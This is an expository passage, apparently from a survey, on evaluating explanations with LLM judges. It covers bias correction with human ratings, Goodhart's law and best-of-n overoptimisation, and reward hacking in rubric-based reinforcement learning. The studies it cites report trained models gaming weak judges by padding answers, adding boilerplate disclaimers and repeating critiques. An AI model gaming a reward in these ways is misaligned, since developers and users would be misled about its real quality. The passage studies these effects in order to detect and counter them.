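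Another test replaces specific reasons with generic filler, such as "The first sentence contains evidence relevant to the second." Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026) used it in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* on explanations from their own system. The system rates the accuracy of summaries, the success of attempts to get harmful instructions from a chatbot, and how much a reader would like a book, and it explains each rating criterion by criterion. A separate judge accepted an explanation as useful only if it identified relevant evidence, connected that evidence to the task, and was too specific to fit a different task.

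The researchers then replaced the text for one randomly chosen criterion in each summary explanation, and for two criteria in the others, with prepared sentences that contained nothing about the case. These are the acceptance rates:

| Task | Original explanations | Partly generic explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 98.2% | 68.0% |
| Chatbot safety | 84.6% | 33.8% |
| Book recommendations | 99.9% | 84.6% |

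The judge clearly responded to the loss of specific content, but it still accepted more than five in six of the partly generic explanations for books. This is not necessarily a mistake, since the remaining criteria may have contained enough information. Replacing every criterion would be a clearer test, because the judge should then reject every explanation. The 99.9% acceptance rate is also too close to the maximum to distinguish a good system from a better one.

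None of the test's acceptance criteria required the evidence to be correct, so a specific but false explanation could pass. Ghari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the judge's verdicts with people's.

They chose a judge from a different model family than the model whose explanations had served as training examples, to address self-preference, the tendency of a language model to favour its own text. Khan and colleagues used judges from two families and kept the lower score, so one judge's inflated score could not raise the result. However, an explanation that both judges overrate still scores too high.

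Judges from different model families can share biases, so adding a second judge is no substitute for human ratings. Maia Polo and colleagues compared six model judges with people on answers to general questions. All six gave more credit for bold text than people did and less for creative, engaging writing. They also favoured long answers less than people did, contrary to the usual concern that model judges overvalue length. The researchers found no significant differences on technical questions, although that sample was smaller.

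### Correcting an average with a few human ratings

People do not have to rate everything to correct a judge's average. Suppose a judge gives 2,000 explanations an average of 4.2 out of 5. People rate a random 100 of them and give an average of 3.6, while the judge's average for the same 100 is 4.3. The judge is 0.7 points too generous on this sample, so the corrected average for all 2,000 is 4.2 − 0.7 = 3.5. In general:

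estimate = average judge score for all explanations + average of (human rating − judge score) in the sample

This estimate is unbiased however generous the judge is. The average difference between people's ratings and the judge's in a random sample is, on average, the same as in the full set. Adding that difference to the judge's average over the full set therefore gives, on average, the mean rating that people would have given.

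An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With n human ratings alone, the variance of the average is σ_H²/n, where σ_H is the spread of the human ratings. If the judge has graded many more explanations than people have, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

variance = (σ_H² + σ_J² − 2ρσ_Hσ_J) / n

Here σ_J is the spread of the judge's scores and ρ is their correlation with individual human ratings. If σ_J equals σ_H, the variance is 2(1 − ρ)σ_H²/n, which is lower than the variance from human ratings alone only if ρ is above 0.5. With a weaker judge, the correction adds more noise than it removes, and the researchers would do better to ignore the judge.

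The solution is to give the judge a weight λ:

estimate = average human rating in the sample + λ × (judge's average for all − judge's average in the sample)

A λ of 1 gives the simple correction and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. In the example, a λ of 0.5 gives 3.6 + 0.5 × (4.2 − 4.3) = 3.55. The variance is now:

variance = (σ_H² + λ²σ_J² − 2λρσ_Hσ_J) / n

It is smallest when λ = ρσ_H/σ_J. Inserting this value leaves:

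smallest variance = (1 − ρ²) × σ_H²/n

Researchers can therefore cut the number of human ratings by a fraction ρ² without losing precision. The table shows how many ratings they need with a judge for every 100 they would need without one, assuming equal spreads.

| Correlation ρ | Simple correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 122 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

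The highest correlation Clinciu and colleagues found for any automatic metric, 0.39, would save about 15% of the human ratings, and a correlation of 0.9 would save 81%. These figures are only a guide, because the formula requires the Pearson correlation with individual ratings, while many studies report rank correlations or use averaged ratings.

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) developed this kind of weighted estimator for text evaluation and proved that no unbiased estimator costs less. The estimator reduced the cost of evaluating summaries and answers to questions by only 7 to 13% with the metrics of the time, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.26 to 0.36 by the formula above.

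A better judge removes only part of this limit. Chaganty and colleagues also point to the instructions given to human raters, which affect how noisy their ratings are. Suppose two people's ratings of the same explanation have a correlation of 0.35, similar to the agreement among Clinciu and colleagues' raters. Even a judge that predicted the average opinion perfectly would have a correlation of only √0.35, or 0.59, with a single rating, so the largest possible saving would be 35%. A saving of 81% would require a correlation of at least 0.81 between raters, which is rare for explanations. Clearer questions for raters can therefore save as much money as a better judge.

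Statisticians now call this approach prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 article by Angelopoulos and colleagues. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes it as combining a few human ratings with many from a judge to produce the narrowest possible confidence interval for the average human rating. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested it on three benchmarks of science, mathematics and general knowledge. With correct labels for 5% of the items, the intervals contained the true value in about 89 to 95% of cases.

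The method has led to more specialised proposals in 2026. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* address estimates from imperfect judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* covers judges whose errors stay within known limits, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* covers small samples.

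These corrections apply to an average and do not identify which explanations the judge got wrong. Maia Polo and colleagues tried to correct individual scores. They used 20 to 320 human labels to fit a model that converts a judge's score into the probability of each human rating. On both their benchmarks, the corrected scores predicted human ratings better than the raw scores did. Their method requires stronger assumptions, in particular that the judge and people respond to the same underlying quality, apart from systematic differences that the model can describe.

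The simple correction requires the human-rated explanations to be a random sample of those the judge graded, and any mistake the raters share carries over into the corrected average. A correction for one system may be wrong for another. If a judge overrates explanations from its own model family by 0.5 points and others by 0.1, subtracting the same amount from both leaves its own family 0.4 points too high relative to the others. Each system in a comparison therefore needs its own human-rated sample, preferably with explanations of the same inputs.

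## Why a score weakens once systems are optimised for it

A judge's errors can also differ between an old system and a new one, especially if developers built the new one to raise the judge's score. The new system can then score higher without explaining better, even if the score agreed with human ratings on earlier explanations. People who rely on a score usually infer from that agreement and the higher score that the new system explains better, but this inference also assumes that score and quality are related in the new system's explanations as they were in the earlier ones.

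Optimising a system for a score can make that score a less reliable measure of explanation quality. Developers can raise a score by training, which changes the model's weights, or by selection, which means generating several explanations and keeping the one that scores highest. They can also rewrite the model's instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these three methods and describes a working product whose instructions were rewritten. The change raised a model judge's pass rate for the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but its precision in identifying defects had not changed.

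### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he observed that patterns in economic data tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms. The examples in the table are invented.

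| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors | The top-scoring explanation happens to share the reference's wording |
| Extremal | Optimisation produces unusual texts, for which the old relationship no longer holds | A judge tested on explanations of 20 to 60 words grades one of 600 |
| Causal | Developers change something that raises the score without improving quality | Every explanation now cites a source, because good ones often did |
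| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the score | A hotel adds popular keywords to its explanations to pass a keyword test |

Regressional errors are unavoidable with any inexact score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is an advantage, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. A coach who knows how closely height and ability are related can lower expectations to match. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the score and what it is meant to measure may change sharply only after extensive optimisation.

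A system can exploit a fault in the score without representing that fault. As Wahi points out, training or selection only has to keep whatever scores well. This also applies to tests of usefulness, such as simulatability, once a system is trained on them.

### Choosing the best of sixteen

Lucky errors alone do not make explanations worse. Suppose that score and quality follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.39, the highest that Clinciu and colleagues found for an automatic metric. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, the expected quality of an explanation is:

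expected quality = 0.39 × score

If a system writes 16 explanations and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in quality is therefore 0.39 × 1.77, or 0.69. The table shows the gains for other numbers of candidates.

| Candidates | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.69 |
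| 100 | 2.51 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.26 |

Selection improves quality, but a developer who took the score at face value would expect more than two and a half times the real improvement. Quality still keeps rising as the system writes more candidates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that this holds whenever quality and the score's errors are independent and normally distributed.

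Selecting explanations by score makes the score less informative about those that remain. Its correlation with quality falls from 0.39 to about 0.17 among the top tenth by score, and to about 0.13 among the top hundredth. The correlation falls because the remaining scores are close together while quality varies almost as much as before, so the fall is not evidence that quality has dropped.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normally distributed errors, the correlation between score and quality among the top scores approaches zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly. The result changes if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. If they are also more common than very high quality, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a very large error than from a very good explanation.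 The correlation among the top scores then becomes negative, and further selection does harm.

### How quality can fall

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, in place of human ratings, which would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones, either by training it or by choosing the highest-scoring of n answers. As optimisation continued, the large model's scores for the answers first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

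For the best of n answers, this formula described the large model's score:

gain = D × (α − β × D), where D = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon the improvement slows and reverses. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per request, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Training the small reward models on more data improved the results and reduced the decline. Because a model stood in for people, the experiment shows only that two models came to disagree. But independent, normally distributed errors could not have produced the decline, so either the errors grew among the answers that optimisation reached, or the optimised model found a fault in the reward model.

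Wahi builds a small example in which every step can be checked. In it, a system produces five kinds of output, with the frequencies, quality and scores shown below. The descriptions are added here for illustration.

| Explanation | Share of outputs | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the topic | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the reason | 30% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| The whole reason | 16% | 0.9 | 0.80 |
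| Half of the reason, padded with the judge's favourite phrases | 3.5% | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Only the judge's favourite phrases | 0.5% | 0.1 | 1 |

The two faulty kinds at the bottom make up only 4% of outputs. If the system writes n explanations, the probability that none is faulty is 0.96ⁿ, which is 85% for four candidates but only 7% for 64. Whenever the candidates include a faulty explanation, a faulty one is selected.

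| Candidates | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Quality peaks at eight candidates, and the highest-scoring of 256 is on average worse than an explanation picked at random. Yet on the system's ordinary outputs, score and quality have a correlation of 0.93. This judge would look excellent in a validation study, and there is a 61% chance that a random sample of 100 explanations would include none made up entirely of phrases the judge scores highly. In the normal model, a correlation of only 0.39 was enough for steady improvement. Agreement on ordinary texts is therefore little help in predicting how strong optimisation will affect quality.

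*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under very general conditions, as selection by score becomes stronger, quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The paper calls the point after which quality declines the "hacking threshold". The score keeps rising past this threshold, so developers need a separate measure of quality to find it.

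Which output a judge misjudges matters as much as the size of the error. In Wahi's second example, the judge overrates the most common output, which is worthless, so selection lowers quality from the start. Wahi also models a limited change of instructions, which can shift the frequencies of the outputs only in a fixed pattern. This method cannot concentrate entirely on the highest-scoring output, so quality ends at 0.60 with the first judge, and it falls to 0.04 with the second.

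No method of optimising for a score is safest in general. Selecting from several candidate explanations can only return what the system already writes, but with enough candidates it will turn up rare faults. Training can make a rare fault common. Changes to a system's instructions are easier to read and reverse than changes to a model's weights, but one sentence in the instructions can affect every later explanation.

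### The HotpotQA leaderboard

Schuff and colleagues looked for Goodhart's law in HotpotQA, a real competition between systems that explain their answers. Each system receives a question and parts of ten Wikipedia articles, and has to answer the question and pick out the sentences that support the answer. These sentences serve as the explanation, so the explanations are extracts, not generated text.

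The public leaderboard ranks systems by a score called joint-F1. For each question, a program multiplies the precision of the answer's words by the precision of the chosen sentences, and does the same for recall. It then combines the two products into an F1 score. Suppose the answer is perfect, and the system chooses both relevant sentences plus two irrelevant ones. Joint precision is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and joint recall is 1, so joint-F1 is 0.67.

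The study covered ten submitted systems and five artificial ones built from the dataset's correct answers and sentences, for example by combining correct answers with random sentences. Each of 75 crowdworkers judged one system on 25 questions from a pool of 100, so five people rated each system. They rated whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide that (utility), and whether it helped them understand how the system had found the answer (consistency). At the end, they rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required. The researchers also measured how long the crowdworkers took.

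Joint-F1 had a moderate correlation with consistency, but most correlations between automatic scores and human measures were below 0.5 on Kendall's τ. The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups measures that tend to rise and fall together. It produced four groups:

| Automatic scores | Human measures in the same group |
|---|---|
| Scores for the answer alone | Rated correctness of the answer |
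| Scores for the sentences alone, joint-F1, exact joint matches | None |
| Joint precision, joint recall, LocA | Consistency, usability, utility and, weakly, time taken |
| Number of words, number of sentences | None |

The score that decides the ranking is therefore not in the same group as any human measure. The grouping is tentative, because only four of the 14 methods for choosing the number of groups supported having four groups, although no other number had more support.

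Joint-F1 can be low even when an explanation is useful. One artificial system gave random answers with the right supporting sentences, so its joint-F1 was only 0.02. But people rated the utility of its explanations at 5.4 out of 7, presumably because the evidence let them see that the answers were wrong.

Another artificial system exposed a fault in LocA, a score for how closely an explanation is coupled to its answer. The formula is:

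LocA = I / (A + O)

I is the number of answers inside the chosen sentences, O the number outside them, and A the total number of answers. If a system chooses every sentence, O is 0. The artificial system did this, choosing an average of 41 sentences and 924 words per question, while the correct explanations averaged 2.4 sentences and 58 words. Both had a LocA of 1.00. People found the artificial system about as usable as the correct explanations, but they rated its consistency lower (5.0 against 6.1) and took longer per question (75 seconds against 41).

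LocA is one of the three automatic scores that fell into the same group as people's ratings of the explanations. A score can therefore track human ratings across existing systems and still be trivially easy to maximise. The system scores only 0.12 on Joint-F1, which does penalise this trick.

### A falling correlation

Schuff and colleagues tested whether joint-F1 had lost validity over time. They calculated its correlation with the human ratings for systems submitted within a 12-month window, and moved the window forward through about three years of submissions. The correlations fell from moderately positive to low and even negative values. The researchers conclude that Goodhart's law affects today's leaderboards.

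Ten systems are too few to establish such a trend. If the submissions were spread evenly, each window would contain only three or four of them. Two unrelated rankings of four systems have a τ of at least 0.67 one time in six, and a negative τ three times in eight. Neighbouring windows also share systems, so one unusual system can affect several points in a row. Larger studies often have this kind of uncertainty too. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites a 2021 analysis of metrics for summaries that found wide confidence intervals for their correlations with human judgement.

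The correlation could also have fallen because scores narrowed at the top, as in the normal model. The published averages of the nine officially ranked systems, out of ten submitted, fit this explanation. The lower four have a joint-F1 between 0.58 and 0.66. In five of their six pairs, the system with the higher joint-F1 is also rated more usable, and the sixth pair is a tie. The upper five have a joint-F1 between 0.71 and 0.77. Joint-F1 and usability agree in only four of their ten pairs, all involving the system that is best on both. If most of the later submissions were near the top, the correlation would fall over time even if developers had exploited no fault in joint-F1.

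Researchers could separate these explanations by having people rate systems that have the same joint-F1, only some of which were tuned to raise it. Lower ratings for the tuned systems would show that optimisation had weakened the score.

Schuff and colleagues recommend re-testing a score's validity periodically and ranking systems on several measures without averaging them. Under this ranking, a system shares first place unless another system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The method makes it harder to win by exploiting one score, but it separates systems poorly. On the six human measures, eight of the 15 systems shared first place, including the one with random answers.

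### Metrics and reward models

Developers competed on HotpotQA's public metric, but a metric can also serve directly as a training reward. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that evaluation metrics and reward models are the same kind of object. Both score generated text, and the score is supposed to match human preferences. They also share faults, such as scoring long or confident-sounding answers too highly. When developers trained systems on word-overlap metrics in the 2010s, they got clumsy text that scored well. Researchers later introduced BLEURT as a metric and then tested it as a reward, and rubrics now serve both purposes.

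According to Gehrmann, researchers in the two fields nevertheless ignore each other's work. In an analysis of up to 300 papers per field and year from 2021 to 2025, citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total. Two small experiments tested whether each field could learn from the other.

In the first, a translation metric from 2022 took a test designed for reward models, which required choosing the better of two translations. These are the percentages of correct choices on the hard cases:

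| Judge | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi, the older metric | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi has 550 million parameters and the Aya model has 32 billion, yet CometKiwi was the best judge of translations into Chinese and almost level with the best for German. It was the worst judge of translations into English.

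The second experiment tested whether summaries in several languages were supported by their source articles. A metric trained for this task correlated at 0.59 with human judgements, while general language models given the human raters' instructions reached 0.42 to 0.50. The metric had been trained on data from the same benchmark, which probably gave it an advantage. Two of the strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed on 89% of the summaries, compared with 73% for human raters, which suggests that the models rely on similar features of the texts.

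These experiments support the claim that the two fields can learn from each other. The stronger claim, that metrics and reward models are the same kind of object, rests on their similar inputs and outputs. Neither experiment trained a system on the scores, so neither shows how reliable the judges would remain under optimisation.

Gehrmann wants to keep evaluation metrics separate from training rewards because of Goodhart's law. A model of human preferences can be accurate for common texts but wrong for rare ones, and optimisation leads systems to produce the rare ones. Gehrmann therefore recommends that the two research fields share methods but not merge, since a merger could leave every developer optimising for the same few benchmarks.

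Using a different metric for evaluation does not always make it independent of tuning. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied machine translation systems whose developers used the same or related metrics for tuning and evaluation. The scores correlated less with human judgement and overstated the systems' quality. Scores of single translations were strongly distorted even when the evaluation metric was only related to the tuning metric. A developer who selects explanations by BLEU and reports ROUGE should expect a similar problem, because both metrics reward words shared with a reference text.

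### Forecasting the real gain

Developers would like to know how much a score will improve explanations before they optimise for it. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, propose a forecast for gentle optimisation, which gives high-scoring texts somewhat more weight without discarding the others:

gain in human rating ≈ A × √d + B × d

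Here d measures how far the weights have moved from their starting point. A is √2 times the correlation between the score and the human ratings, times the standard deviation of those ratings. B is a correction that depends on how good the texts with very high or very low scores are. If A is positive and B negative, the gains begin to level off. In the normal model above, B is zero.

Two scores with the same correlation can have different values of B, so the forecast uses information that the correlation leaves out. To estimate A and B, developers need a sample of texts that each have at least two human ratings. For example, a developer could use 300 rated texts to make a forecast before generating 1,000 new candidates and optimising them against a reward model.

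Choi and colleagues tested the forecast on summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the texts, predicted the gain on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits. At d = 0.1, giving more weight to summaries that GPT-4o scored highly raised the average human rating by 0.068 points. The forecast was off by 0.012 points on average, compared with 0.017 without B. Including B also reduced the average error in the other three tests, though only slightly for stories.

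The forecast's main limitation is that it requires gentle optimisation. Choi and colleagues checked it mainly up to d = 0.1, but choosing the better of two texts corresponds to a d of about 0.19, and choosing the best of 16 to about 1.8. For Wahi's five kinds of output, the formulas give an A of 0.45 and a B of 0.005. These values predict steady improvement, but quality falls after eight candidates. Choi and colleagues state that their method makes no forecast for optimisation this strong.

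Real training can also achieve less than ideal reweighting. When the researchers trained a small language model on preferences from one reward model and measured the gain with another, it was about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same d. A developer who picks the best of 16 explanations still needs people to rate a random sample of those selected, because ratings of ordinary outputs may include too few of the texts that the score overrates.

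## Training and grading with the same rubric or judge

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) trained a system with ROUGE as its only reward. The system got the study's highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but human raters found its summaries the least readable. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggested that using ROUGE as both the reward and the test probably amplifies ROUGE's faults.

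Developers now often train on rubrics instead, because rubrics can cover open questions whose answers no program can check. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists applications to text, images, audio and multi-step tasks. As with ROUGE, the risk is that a system learns what the judge accepts or what the rubric leaves out, which then counts as progress on a test that uses the same judge or rubric.

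### Turning a rubric into a reward

A model judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program combines the marks into a reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this formula:

reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of faults absent) / total weight

Faults have negative weights in the rubric, but the formula ignores the minus sign. Here is an invented rubric for the truck pair:

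| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that leaning over the truck means touching it | 5 |
| Mentions that a pickup truck is a truck | 3 |
| Contains a false statement | −2 |

The explanation "He leans over the truck, so his body touches it" gets a reward of (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. A longer explanation that mentions both facts but adds that pickup trucks are always orange gets (5 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.8. The explanation with the false statement therefore gets a higher reward even when the judge marks every criterion correctly. If the judge overlooks the false statement, the reward is 1.

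During training, the system writes several answers to each question, and the training method makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all the answers to a question earn the same reward, the rubric doesn't help the system improve on that question. In a run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers received full credit on 41.2% of questions.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) argues that a system's score on the rubric used to train it is bound to rise. The rise alone does not show whether the system improved or merely learned the judge's quirks.

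### How a weak judge inflates the reward

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of such a rise comes from a judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained one version with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge is much cheaper, which is partly why developers use such judges. A panel of three models that played no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to answers to 300 test questions per field.

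Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They defined the exploitation rate as:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel models reject the same four, the exploitation rate is 40%. A credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel model accepts the criterion, so the measure is conservative.

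| Training judge | Field | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The starting values partly reflect ordinary errors, because GPT-4o-mini already wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria on the untrained model's answers. Some new credits would therefore have been wrong even without exploitation. The rise is better evidence that the model learned to trigger the judge's errors, but the model may instead have run out of real improvements, which would also make wrong credits a larger share of the new ones.

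The panel's scores suggest that real improvement stopped partway through training. In medicine with the weak judge, the panel's average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. The model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then falling to 0.277. Training with the strong judge brought it to 0.316 by step 450. Training with the weak judge therefore helped overall, but much less than that judge's reward suggested, and the later steps did some harm.

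The problem also occurred in larger models. When the researchers repeated the medical training with the weak judge on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rates for the strong judge are harder to interpret. The researchers compared the judges with medical and science experts on other answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) scored about 80, the panel models scored between 79 and 81, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. Since the strong judge matched the experts as well as the panel models did, some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

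Mahmoud and colleagues had language models classify all 53,447 wrong credits. They found three kinds of error, illustrated here with the truck pair:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for both steps of the inference, and the explanation gives one |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The explanation says only that the man leans over the truck, and the judge fills in the touching |
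| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for touching, and the explanation says the man is near the truck |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and barely changed during training. The model collected more credits of the same kinds and did not seem to move on to new tricks.

The researchers also looked for a way to stop training in time without paying for a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely the same model was to write them without it:

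gap = average of log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)

A gap near zero means that the model has learned to write as though it had been given the rubric. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. The weak judges' rewards peaked at or near the end of training, so they gave no signal to stop. But the gap measures only how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

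### When the rubric is incomplete

Such a fault can do harm even with a good judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the version trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

When judging without the rubric, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

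| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This probably happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the absence of errors or other faults carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should mention, but they can hardly list every way it could be wrong, padded or off topic.

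Adding statements is therefore an easy way to earn reward. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a standard sentence about seeing a doctor can satisfy many of those criteria. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

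Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria also tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of their claims that were false was not higher (−0.01). The trained model may therefore have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. The researchers present this mechanism as plausible rather than proven, because they did not run the most direct test, which would be to train a model on a rubric with different weights.

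The panel's preference for the original model also depends on the judges' instructions. Judges had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness used the number of errors rather than their proportion, so a longer answer with the same error rate would score lower. These criteria are reasonable for medical advice, but they penalise what the training increased. The preference was much weaker on HealthBench questions: excluding ties, the judges chose the original in 57% of comparisons, compared with 82% on the study's own questions. Each setting had only one training run.

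*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar conflict in medical consultations. The trained model improved on the usual rubric score but got worse on criteria the researchers had kept out of training. Judges from two model families, given no rubric, both preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. This makes it less likely that Mahmoud and colleagues' result comes only from their instructions.

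The order of an answer's content can matter too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a system trained on a sum of rubric points. The system could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. An explanation can have the same fault if it gives the reason only after true but minor facts.

### Removing criteria at random

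One proposed remedy is to make the rubric less predictable. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rrubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions from other benchmarks. The researchers did not train with the independent judge because it costs about twenty times as much to run.

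In ordinary training of the largest model on medicine, both scores rose at first. The independent score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the independent score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

Rubric Dropout removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to the same question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable, and the final test uses the full rubric. The method is meant to keep a trick for meeting one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy list to look "well-organized", from being rewarded every time.

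These are the independent judge's scores for the largest model, in percent:

| Criteria removed | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with none removed. In medicine, removing about 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse score late in training than removing none, possibly because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

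The gains in medicine are also uncertain. The largest was 3 points, for the model with 4 billion parameters, whose average rose from 23.2 to 26.2. But when the researchers repeated the same dropout training, the average was only 23.1. The science gain of 7 points is larger than the difference between these two runs, but it comes from a single run for each setting.

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, so a trick can still earn reward after one version of a criterion is removed. The researchers therefore also removed similarly worded criteria in groups. When they removed half of the criteria, grouping raised the largest model's late score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

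Stopping training at the right time would help more. In both fields, the ordinary model's peak was higher than any late average with dropout. But developers need the independent judge's scores to find that peak, and once they use those scores to choose which version to keep, the judge is no longer independent. They then need another judge, or people, for the final test.

### Excessive critiques and empty openings

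Changing the rubric also does little good if the score has an obvious loophole. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to choose the better of two answers and write a critique, which is a generated explanation of the choice. The models often chose correctly for bad reasons. Even for strong commercial models, about a quarter to a third of the correct choices came with a flawed critique.

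The researchers therefore also rewarded critiques that resembled human ones. They first used recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model learned to write too many critiques, since each one might match a human point and recall didn't penalize extra ones. Its reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse.

In an earlier test on 49 critiques, a version of recall was the most accurate way to tell good critiques from bad, and it was right in 94% of cases. But those critiques came from models that had not been trained to raise recall. The researchers switched to F1, which also penalises points that the human critic did not make. After long training, the model exploited another loophole by repeating identical critiques, so the researchers told the judge to check for repetition first.

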